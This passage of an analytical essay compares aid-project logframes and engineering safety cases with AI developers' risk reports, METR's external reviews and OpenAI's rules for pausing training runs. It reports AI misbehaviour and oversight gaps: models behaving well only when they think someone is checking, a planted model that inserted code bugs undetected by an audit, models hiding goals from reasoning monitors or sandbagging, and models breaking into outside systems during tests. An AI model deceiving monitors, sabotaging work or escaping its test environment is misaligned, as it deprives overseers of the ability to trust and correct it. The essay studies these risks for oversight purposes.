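Anthropic relies most on the first method and describes data from real use as "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness. This is true of a model that behaves badly whenever it isn't in a test. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as another kind of grader, so a model that wanted to please graders might also behave well in real use as long as it thought someone was checking.

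The planted model is the most useful check in the table because someone knew the right answer in advance. Sending a water laboratory a sample known to contain bacteria tests it in the same way. Anthropic's planted model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit did not detect it. Anthropic replies that its staff don't currently use models in a way that would trigger this behavior. That limits the immediate danger, but it also means the audit's clean results apply only to how staff work now, which a new tool could change.

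Anthropic also tries to keep its tests from becoming targets. It says it does not train models directly on its alignment audits or against its monitors. When staff find a subtle problem in an audit, they build a separate, simpler test and use it to develop a fix, then train the model on data that differ from both the audit and the simpler test. They can then use the audit to check whether the fix works beyond the cases it was designed for. An aid agency could do something similar by paying staff according to one measure and judging the project by another.

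The separation was imperfect because a technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, which would make that reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

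## Who writes and reviews these documents, and under what incentives

A model may learn to write reasoning that pleases its grader, and people who write plans also have readers to please. Aid planners write for whoever decides whether to fund their programs. AI developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, but they also write for regulators, customers and critics.

### Plans written to get funding

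The British aid ministry adopted the logframe in 1986. Eight years later, one of its officials admitted that staff treated it as a "desk exercise", usually done at the last minute "to secure funding", and weren't planning with it. Gasper, who quotes the official, adds that early logframes typically summarized projects that someone had already designed. A planner who noticed a doubtful assumption at that stage could change little beyond the wording.

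The charities that apply for the money gave Bakewell and Garbutt a similar account. An organization that helps local charities prepare logframes said the only reason for preparing them was that funders required it. Another charity called its planning method a "logical framework approach" only because its funder wanted one. Bakewell and Garbutt describe this as using the logframe as a brand, which can hide how a charity really works. Some charities also act as a "buffer" between funders and local partners. They can write the logframe themselves and let their partners plan in their own way, so the people drilling the wells may never see the assumptions column.

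Managers who oversaw many projects tended to like logframes, because a short summary made their work easier. People closer to the projects were less convinced. A manager might enjoy receiving logframes from partners but resent having to write one for a funder.

An applicant who is honest about risk can lose funding to one who exaggerates, unless the funder can tell which of them is honest. Suppose two charities have equally good projects, each with a 60% chance of success, but one writes 60% in its application and the other writes 90%. A funder who believes them both will choose the second. A funder who has learned to subtract 30 points from everyone's estimate will also choose the second, and will think the honest charity's project has only a 30% chance.

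The World Bank tries to correct for this by having its evaluators rate each project after the project team does. When the evaluators change a team's rating, they usually lower it. In Raimondo's matched comparisons, projects with good monitoring and evaluation scored 0.33 to 0.40 points higher than those with poor monitoring in the evaluators' ratings, but only 0.14 to 0.17 points higher in the teams' own. Relative to the evaluators' ratings, the teams' ratings were therefore about 0.2 points more generous where monitoring was poor. Teams may have been too optimistic where their claims were hard to check, or the evaluators may have marked down good projects for poor records, as their rules require.

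An AI developer is both the applicant and the funder. It doesn't have to impress anyone else before going ahead, so it has one less reason to hide risks. But nobody else can turn the project down, and the developer earns money from a model only by releasing it.

### A safety case that became paperwork

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the plane's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

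Most of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for thirty years. Writing the safety case meant documenting what they already believed, and Haddon-Cave called it a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished, and the ministry's team accepted the safety case.

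The project also had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, its staff supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. Any reader could have found the open hazards, so the problem in this case was more that the people responsible for checking the document didn't look than that the writers had hidden their doubts.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of setting out to show that a system was safe. Anthropic chose the name "risk report" for a related reason. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, rather than arguing that it met a fixed standard.

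One disaster can't show whether safety cases generally do more good than harm. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research that could, and found very little. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the theory of safety cases, so they are not hostile critics. They point out that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, because their effects are hard to measure. Gasper similarly complains that aid funders demanded accountability from others but were slow to evaluate methods like the logframe.

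Habli and colleagues want researchers to test rival explanations of how writing a safety case affects the people who write it. The work may help engineers understand their system better, in which case having software write the document would lose much of the benefit. Or people who set out to argue that a system is safe may mostly notice the evidence that it is, in which case a hostile reviewer would help more than a better template.

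### The review of Anthropic's pilot report

A few months before its first full risk report, Anthropic published a practice version about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the drafts and could see evidence that the public could not. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the internal team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

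METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepted the conclusion, but raised three issues that it considered significant:

- The model might hide a bad goal without ever reasoning about it in writing, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss it.
- Evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment more than Anthropic allowed.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it worked out how complex an act of sabotage would have to be, especially for sabotaging safety research or tampering with training data.

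METR also raised some minor issues. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then give it less to do. METR replied that a model might prefer to wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also cited exercises in which its auditors caught models with planted faults. METR thought this unsurprising, because the faults were broad and easy to trigger, and said it was little evidence that the auditors would catch rarer ones.

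METR listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review, and three significant and nine minor ones in the final version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between. The count is only a rough guide to how much changed, because some of the final issues were new and METR had raised others in conversation.

The most useful thing METR did was to ask a factual question. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not punished the model for writing down reasoning about deception or other misbehavior. Such training could teach a model to leave that reasoning out. Anthropic first indicated that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised the report. It blamed "internal miscommunications" that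 became clear only because of METR's questions, and said that working with METR had sped up changes to its training. (This did not end the problem. The technical error that gave Claude Mythos Preview's reward code access to its reasoning came to light the following year.)

Something similar happened in August 2026, when Anthropic found the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR. In both cases an outsider's request made the company check its own records. For this to work, METR needed only a reason to ask and someone who had to answer, not better judgment than Anthropic's staff.

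METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched. METR also could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the model than into earlier ones.

Writing the report seems to have been useful even apart from the reviews. Bowman says it took six months and required talking to hundreds of people. While writing it, the team found a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine pathways. This is some evidence that writing a safety case helps people understand their system better.

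But the pilot was an easy test of candor. Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May 2025 when the report came out in October, and Anthropic's safety policy didn't yet require such reports. The company could therefore admit to weaknesses without having to delay a release. The logframe worked better as a way of thinking than as a condition for funding, and risk reports may likewise become less useful once a release depends on them.

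### What METR could see, and when

METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports, on terms that have varied a lot. The table compares the pilot with two reviews of the August 2026 report: one on misalignment by Jurkovic and colleagues, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
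| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 pilot | The unredacted report, internal documents, and answers to its questions | Read the review first but changed nothing |
| August 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| August 2026, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

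The last two differ because Anthropic changed its policy. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The misalignment review began under the old terms.

All of these reviews came out after the models were in use. The two on the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it. Reviewing after release can be easier. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer assessing the same argument before release would not have had that evidence.

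METR's review of the automated research section of the February report has the same feature. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to its staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* after Anthropic revised the section, but still thought the argument did not adequately support the conclusion.

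Under the World Bank's "no benefit of the doubt" rule, weak evidence would have lowered the rating itself. METR judges the argument and the conclusion separately, which gives readers more information, but a company can publish a weak argument and still report that an independent reviewer agreed with its conclusion. The Bank's rule gives teams a stronger reason to keep good records.

On the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters more than one over a survey, because a company can fix a weak argument by rewriting it, but an early warning is supposed to make people act differently.

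### How independent the reviewers are

Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, complaining that METR has too few staff, is too close to the companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

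Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Bowman says METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic at the time of the pilot. The criteria don't cover friendship or the wish to be invited back. METR accepted the main conclusion in all four reviews described above other than the one on misalignment. We'd expect that if the risk was low, but also if a reviewer found it awkward to disagree. METR's blunt criticism of the February report counts somewhat against the second explanation. A better test would be to give METR a report with planted errors and see how many it found.

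The complaint that reviewers lack authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer whose access depends on the company can embarrass it but can't force it to stop what it is doing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR says the companies had no right to approve what it published, but also that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

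Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, can insist on outside review. It had not used this power when the August report came out, and thezvi thinks it should use it next time.

### Whether reviewers can tell good work from bad

Even an independent reviewer with full access may be a poor judge. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI models as judges by having them choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

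The human figure isn't very comforting either, since one person disagrees with the experts' label nearly a quarter of the time. A majority vote of three such people would be right about 87% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Reviewers who trained together and share an office will make more of the same mistakes, so voting would help less. This is a reason to use reviewers from different fields, even if nobody doubts their honesty.

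Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from checking a finished document. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude began by disclosing that it was a Claude model reviewing a risk assessment of Claude models, and called the section largely faithful to the record. It then made three criticisms:

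- One part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, though it could have published a less detailed version.

Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it hadn't had time to address the first two in more detail.

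Claude's general approval is weak evidence here, because the section is about whether models like Claude can hide things. If they can, we would expect a reassuring review from one of them. The specific criticisms are more useful because someone else can check them. For example, a METR employee with access to the redacted incident could judge whether the public should know about it.

### Whether independent review fixes weak plans

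Aid agencies have had independent evaluators for decades, but weak plans persisted, including in most of the World Bank's country programs. USAID's reviewers complained in 1983 about planners who filled in boxes without regard to logic, and the British official made much the same complaint in 1994.

German aid planners tried bringing in outsiders earlier. Under ZOPP, an external moderator guided a group of people with different interests as they wrote the plan. But for a long time only headquarters staff attended the crucial first workshop. According to the critics Gasper cites, planners often skipped the analysis of who had a stake in the project, and usually ignored the results when they did do it. The workshops became a ritual, and a moderator couldn't make up for the absence of people who knew the local conditions.

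Still, the record doesn't show that review is useless. Evaluators rate the monitoring and evaluation of World Bank projects, and the share rated good more than doubled in the ten years to 2023. Some of the increase may come from teams learning what evaluators like, but better data are useful anyway. Without independent evaluators, we wouldn't know about most of the failures. Their main weakness was having no say while projects were being planned. They rated projects that had already ended, often using the projects' own data, and could not withhold money from a plan with a missing link.

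QinetiQ was supposed to check the Nimrod's safety case before the ministry accepted it, so it had a chance to influence the decision. It failed because its staff didn't read the material. A reviewer therefore needs both the power to delay a decision and some reason to look hard for problems. A rule that only requires a company to hire a reviewer doesn't guarantee either.

The new American rules mostly settle whether there will be an outside reviewer. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm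 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without checking whether the tests support the main claim, much as an evaluator can confirm that a project built twenty pumps without checking whether the pumps served their purpose. The Illinois audits start in 2028 and happen once a year, while Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so an auditor may also be checking an argument about models that the company has already replaced.

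## What happens to the document when events contradict it

AI models change between audits, and the conditions around aid projects change too. When events contradict a plan or a safety case, the people responsible for it can revise the document, ignore it, or carry on as though it were still true. Aid agencies have a long history of ignoring such plans or acting as though they still held.

### The lock-frame

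Gasper uses the term "lock-frame" for a logframe that staff fill in, get approved and never update. Solem interviewed USAID's evaluation officers in 1987 and reported that people often treated logframes as fixed blueprints. Solem thought the agency had to keep reviewing its assumptions and adjusting its plans, and described this as logical but not common practice.

Bakewell and Garbutt found that organizations could in theory revise a logframe during a project, at least up to the level of outputs, but rarely did. One funder's representative claimed to encourage charities to review their logframes, but also thought that a well-designed one wouldn't need changing. A charity that heard both would probably conclude that asking for a change meant admitting that its logframe was badly designed.

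One charity described a partner in Central America whose logframe included a new building to let a social business expand. The business turned out to be losing money. The partner still felt bound to put up the building, and eventually came to the charity "to beg for clearance to postpone construction".

The building was an output, and the next step in the results chain assumed that the business was worth expanding. Once that assumption failed, finishing the building would have met the indicator but wasted the money. Nothing in the story suggests that the charity would have refused an earlier request. The story is only a few lines long and has no figures, and it ended well because the partner finally asked. If other partners went ahead with buildings like this one, their funders may never have heard about it.

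Gasper gives three reasons why staff on German projects avoided rethinking their plans. They were afraid of seeming to admit a mistake, they felt tied to their partners, and they didn't want the work of new approvals and appraisal missions. Whoever proposes a change bears most of these burdens while other people get most of the benefit, so a plan can stay in force long after everyone involved has stopped believing in it.

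Distrust makes this worse. According to Gasper, a funder that doesn't trust a charity tends to freeze objectives at every level, especially the lower ones, because effects at the higher levels are hard to demonstrate. But the lower levels are activities and outputs, which staff most need to change as they learn. Suppose tests in the water project showed that the pumps were fine but the water was getting dirty in people's homes. The charity might do more good by spending the rest of its money on covered storage jars, but a distrustful funder would still want all twenty pumps.

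In many organizations, staff put the logframe away once work began and got it out again when headquarters or the funder asked to see it. Staff who ignored the plan wouldn't put up a useless building just because it called for one, but the plan could still cause trouble later. Funders often asked outside evaluators, who had usually played no part in the planning, to judge the project against its original indicators. A project that had sensibly changed course could then look like a failure.

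### When everyone has agreed to the plan

Bakewell and Garbutt found that plans are harder to revise when more of the people affected have helped to write them. One charity spent two years writing a logframe for a water project. Some charities said that a logframe that had taken so many hours to negotiate was too valuable to reopen. One reported that its partners had become ashamed of departing from the plan, even when circumstances had changed.

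The plan is hard to change partly because so many people have to agree again. If twelve groups signed it and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting a change, the chance that all twelve accept it is only 54%.

This is a poor reason to leave people out, since the nutrition project in Bangladesh failed partly because nobody had asked about mothers-in-law. It is better to decide, while everyone is still together, which parts of the plan staff can change without calling another meeting. The same advice might suit AI developers. Anthropic's pilot risk report took six months of work, and nobody there would want to repeat that whenever a new test result came in.

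### The rise and fall of ZOPP

Germany's aid planners tried harder than most to make planning a continuing process. Around 1980, GTZ began new studies of the logframe with help from Practical Concepts Incorporated, the firm that wrote the original manual. They produced ZOPP, whose name is a German abbreviation for "objectives-oriented project planning". As Gasper describes it, a group worked through these steps:

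1. Identify the groups and viewpoints involved in the problem.
2. Draw a "problem tree" of causes and effects, such as "no pumps", "families drink dirty water" and "children fall ill".
3. Turn it into a tree of objectives, such as "working pumps", "clean water" and "healthy children".
4. Compare the possible courses of action and choose one.
5. Write the chosen course into a matrix, with the outside influences as assumptions.

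Staff were supposed to go through similar steps at each later stage to fill in the details and review the plan. ZOPP therefore had revision built in, unlike the original four-by-four matrix. By the early 1990s, the Norwegian and Danish aid agencies and the European Community had adopted versions of ZOPP.

Many at GTZ said that ZOPP gave projects clearer objectives and involved more people. But the finished matrices became "bibles and blueprints", in Gasper's words, and people did not normally rethink them. The problem trees were often simplistic. Starting with "what is your problem?" also drew attention away from what people could already do and what they hoped for.

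Projects typically stopped using the method when the foreign money and staff left. It was so complicated that even the foreign staff often needed a specialist moderator. Local managers would presumably have kept at least a simpler version if it had helped them make decisions.

GTZ officially downgraded ZOPP and logframes, then relaunched them in 1996 and 1997 as one set of tools among many, to be used flexibly and selectively. It also considered a "minimum planning framework" that would fix only the strategic goals and the limits on inputs and leave as much as possible for staff and partners to work out during the project.

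In 2000, Gasper thought it was too early to judge the new approach, because each earlier generation of logframe had taken a dozen years or more to judge. ZOPP was relaunched about sixteen years after its launch. An AI safety method could be obsolete long before anyone had that much experience with it. The cyber inability template, for example, was usable for the strongest models for less than two years.

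### Giving staff more freedom

The charity ActionAid adopted a more flexible system in 2000. Bakewell and Garbutt report that it writes three-year plans and updates them every year, after reviews that are meant to include poor people and partner organizations. Outside consultants review the work after three to five years. Because the plan is reviewed every year, nobody has to admit a mistake to reopen it.

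In a 2004 review of the system, Guijt found that ActionAid still needed a better balance between numbers and other kinds of information. That finding is about management and doesn't show whether poor people were better off.

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) compares aid agencies that controlled projects tightly from headquarters with agencies that gave their field staff more freedom, using eight case studies and a database of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies. That freedom was especially valuable where conditions were unpredictable and where success was hard to measure. Tight control can work well for a job like building a road, since headquarters can specify the road in advance and check that it exists.

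The sample is smaller than it sounds, because the amount of freedom is a characteristic of the agency, and there are only nine agencies, which also differ in many other ways. Honig partly addresses this by looking at how much each agency's results worsen in unpredictable places. An agency that was better everywhere would not produce this pattern. Still, the outcomes are success ratings, which depend on each project's objectives, so an agency that lets staff revise those objectives might find it easier to report success.

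The main objection to flexibility is that it weakens accountability. The water project can hardly fail if it can change its purpose from "households drink clean water" to "villages have working pumps" after tests show the water is dirty. Dropping the matrix can also cause problems. Bakewell and Garbutt heard from one organization that had dropped it but kept objectives, indicators and risks. The organization found that partners could then more easily write proposals whose steps didn't connect.

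The objection is good for goals but weaker for activities. A funder can hold a charity to the goal of providing clean water and let it choose between pumps and storage jars, which is roughly how GTZ's minimum framework would have worked. Targets can be somewhat flexible too. Gasper mentions a proposal for "target corridors", which would replace a precise figure such as 80% of households with a range.

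The charity could also keep every old version of the plan, with the date and reason for each change. An evaluator could then see whether the charity switched to storage jars because of the first water tests, or lowered its target a week before the final evaluation.

### Four Anthropic reports

Anthropic's risk reports come out so often that they are unlikely to become lock-frames. The company has published four documents on misalignment or sabotage in less than a year:

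| Date | Models mainly covered | Rating of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

(The February entry is the company's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The wider risk report that it published the same month also covered biological weapons and automated research.)

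The reports were about different models, so a change in a claim doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier version was wrong. These are some of the claims that can be followed from one report to another:

| Subject | Earlier | Later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount | It corrected this before publishing the pilot, then in April disclosed an error affecting about 8% of training episodes for a newer model | Weakened |
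| What the alignment assessment can detect | METR thought the pilot allowed too little for evaluation awareness | The August report still relies on the assessment, but lists evaluation awareness as a limitation | Kept, with a caveat |
| Automated AI research | In February, Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job | In August the risk was "low", but with less confidence because the best tests had saturated | Weakened |
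| Pathways to catastrophe | Nine in the pilot | Eight in August | At least one dropped or merged |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Not enough to change the rating | Enough to raise it from "very low" to "low" | Added |

The allowance in the last row explains the change in rating. Anthropic made it after its eight claims had supported a rating of "very low", and later linked the allowance to the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

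Raising the rating was a reasonable response, but it adjusts the argument only at the end, so readers can't tell which earlier parts the break-ins damaged or how much each contributed to the increase. The break-ins might show that models behave worse than the company thought, that its monitoring misses more than it thought, or that its list of pathways is too short. The company would address the first by changing its training, the second by improving its monitoring, and the third by extending the list.

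Still, Anthropic changed its conclusion within weeks of finding the problem, much faster than the aid projects that kept following plans nobody believed in. But in a series of new reports, a claim can disappear without anyone saying whether it was wrong, out of date or moved elsewhere. A lock-frame at least leaves the original prediction where an evaluator can find it. Each new risk report could include a page listing the main claims of the last one and what happened to each.

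### Which claims could have been proved wrong

Nobody could have refuted "very low" by waiting to see what happened. Suppose one reader takes it to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe before the next report, and another takes it to mean 1 in 20, a risk fifty times as large. The chance of getting through a year, or four such periods, without a catastrophe is 99.6% on the first reading and 81% on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two readings equally likely would, after a year without a catastrophe, give the first only a 55% chance of being right.

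Several lower-level claims were precise enough to be proved false, and were, including Anthropic's statement about training pressure and the statement in its test prompts that the models had no internet access. A safety case that relied on the biological weapons filters covering all use could also have been refuted during the eleven months when some contractors' chats went unfiltered.

Logframes have the same pattern, because "twenty working pumps" is easier to check than "improved health". In safety cases the pattern is partly unavoidable, since the top claim is about an event everyone hopes will never happen.

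A developer could attach a prediction to the top claim, such as "no model will gain unauthorized access to an outside system during our tests". If Anthropic had written this in February 2026, later incidents would have contradicted it. If it had written that no model had ever done this, the claim would have been false when published, because the earliest known break-in was in January, though nobody at the company knew that until August. So a precise claim helps only if someone is also looking for evidence against it.

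### Safety cases that update

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two early steps in ordinary safety engineering that also help show when a safety case needs revising. Engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually with the parts they control inside it, and state the conditions under which they claim it is safe.

A safety case may no longer apply if the developer connects the model to a new tool or starts using it for work that the case didn't consider. Anthropic's isolation failure can be described in this way too, because the company was wrong about what its test machines were connected to. Long doubts that these engineering methods will carry over easily to advanced AI, since applying them raises unanswered scientific questions.

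Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, propose automating part of the revision. They borrow the "safety performance indicator" from work on self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measure with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measure crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has the support it needs, and people have to repair the argument or change the AI system. They demonstrate the approach on a safety case template for cyberattacks.

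In the invented biological weapons case, the first subclaim was that the model adds little at the points where novices get stuck. The developer could repeat the trial every three months with the latest tools, and set a limit of five percentage points on the difference in success rates between novices with and without the model. If the difference were eight points, the developer would mark the subclaim and the main claim above it as broken, without having to wait for the next report or for someone to become concerned.

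This is much better than the word "little", but the developer still has to choose the right things to measure, because an ability that stays hidden in the trial would leave the indicator unchanged. Someone also needs the authority to stop the work, since software can mark a claim as broken without anyone acting on it.

### OpenAI's rules for stopping a training run

OpenAI had occasion to use that authority in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security procedures, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its monitoring tools are supposed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test immediately.

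In September, OpenAI published wider guidelines for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It expects them to change as it learns more. The details here come from a Chinese news account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The guidelines give several people, and one automatic rule, the power to stop a run:

| When | What happens | Who can stop the run |
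| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a run starts or continues | A staff member writes a "dissent report" looking for holes in the safety case, the training team responds, and senior leaders review it | Each senior reviewer has a veto. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| Nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | The run pauses | Nobody has to decide |
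| A new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case | The company puts into action a plan to pause every affected run | Whoever the plan puts in charge |

Under these rules someone has to justify continuing, whereas the Central American partner had to beg for permission to stop. The dissent report may also help with the fear of admitting mistakes that Gasper found at GTZ, since criticizing a colleague's plan is easier when you have been assigned to do it.

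A weakness of the half-hour limit is that it creates pressure to have fewer alerts. Suppose the monitors send 100 alerts a week and staff can dismiss 95 of them in time. The other five would each pause a run, and after a few weeks the training team would want less sensitive monitors. OpenAI's guidelines counter this pressure by requiring monitors that catch nearly all misbehavior of known types. For new types, the limit may not matter much, because the half hour starts only when a monitor flags something. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

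Fortune also notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

The named reviewers all work for OpenAI, and two of the three posts are research jobs, so the people with vetoes may want the run to go ahead. There are reportedly some protections against this. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, also get access to the safety case.

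Making one leader responsible could encourage that person to be careful before an incident, but also to play it down afterward. Other parts of the guidelines make it harder to play down an incident. The company is supposed to keep records of its agents' work that nobody can alter, notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings once an investigation ends.

| Document | What leads to a revision | Who can stop the work |
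| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical logframe | A request from the partner, which rarely comes | The funder |
| Anthropic's risk reports | A new report every three to six months | Anthropic |
| Dynamic safety case | A measure crosses its threshold | Whoever the developer gives that power |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A new run, or a problem that might invalidate the safety case | Each senior reviewer, or an automatic pause |

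Some critics doubt that a safety case will stop anything important. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a stricter arrangement, in which a company that fails to convince outside auditors must halt development until it addresses their concerns. Westover objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover argues that auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgment, under strong pressure to let the work continue, and that companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

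Westover also thinks that blocking dangerous releases may come too late and does nothing about other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the timing problem because they apply during training. But if nobody can say what a convincing safety case would look like, a reviewer with a veto still has no clear standard for using it. OpenAI's two-week pause came after its models had broken into another company, and a break-in is much easier to act on than a weak argument.
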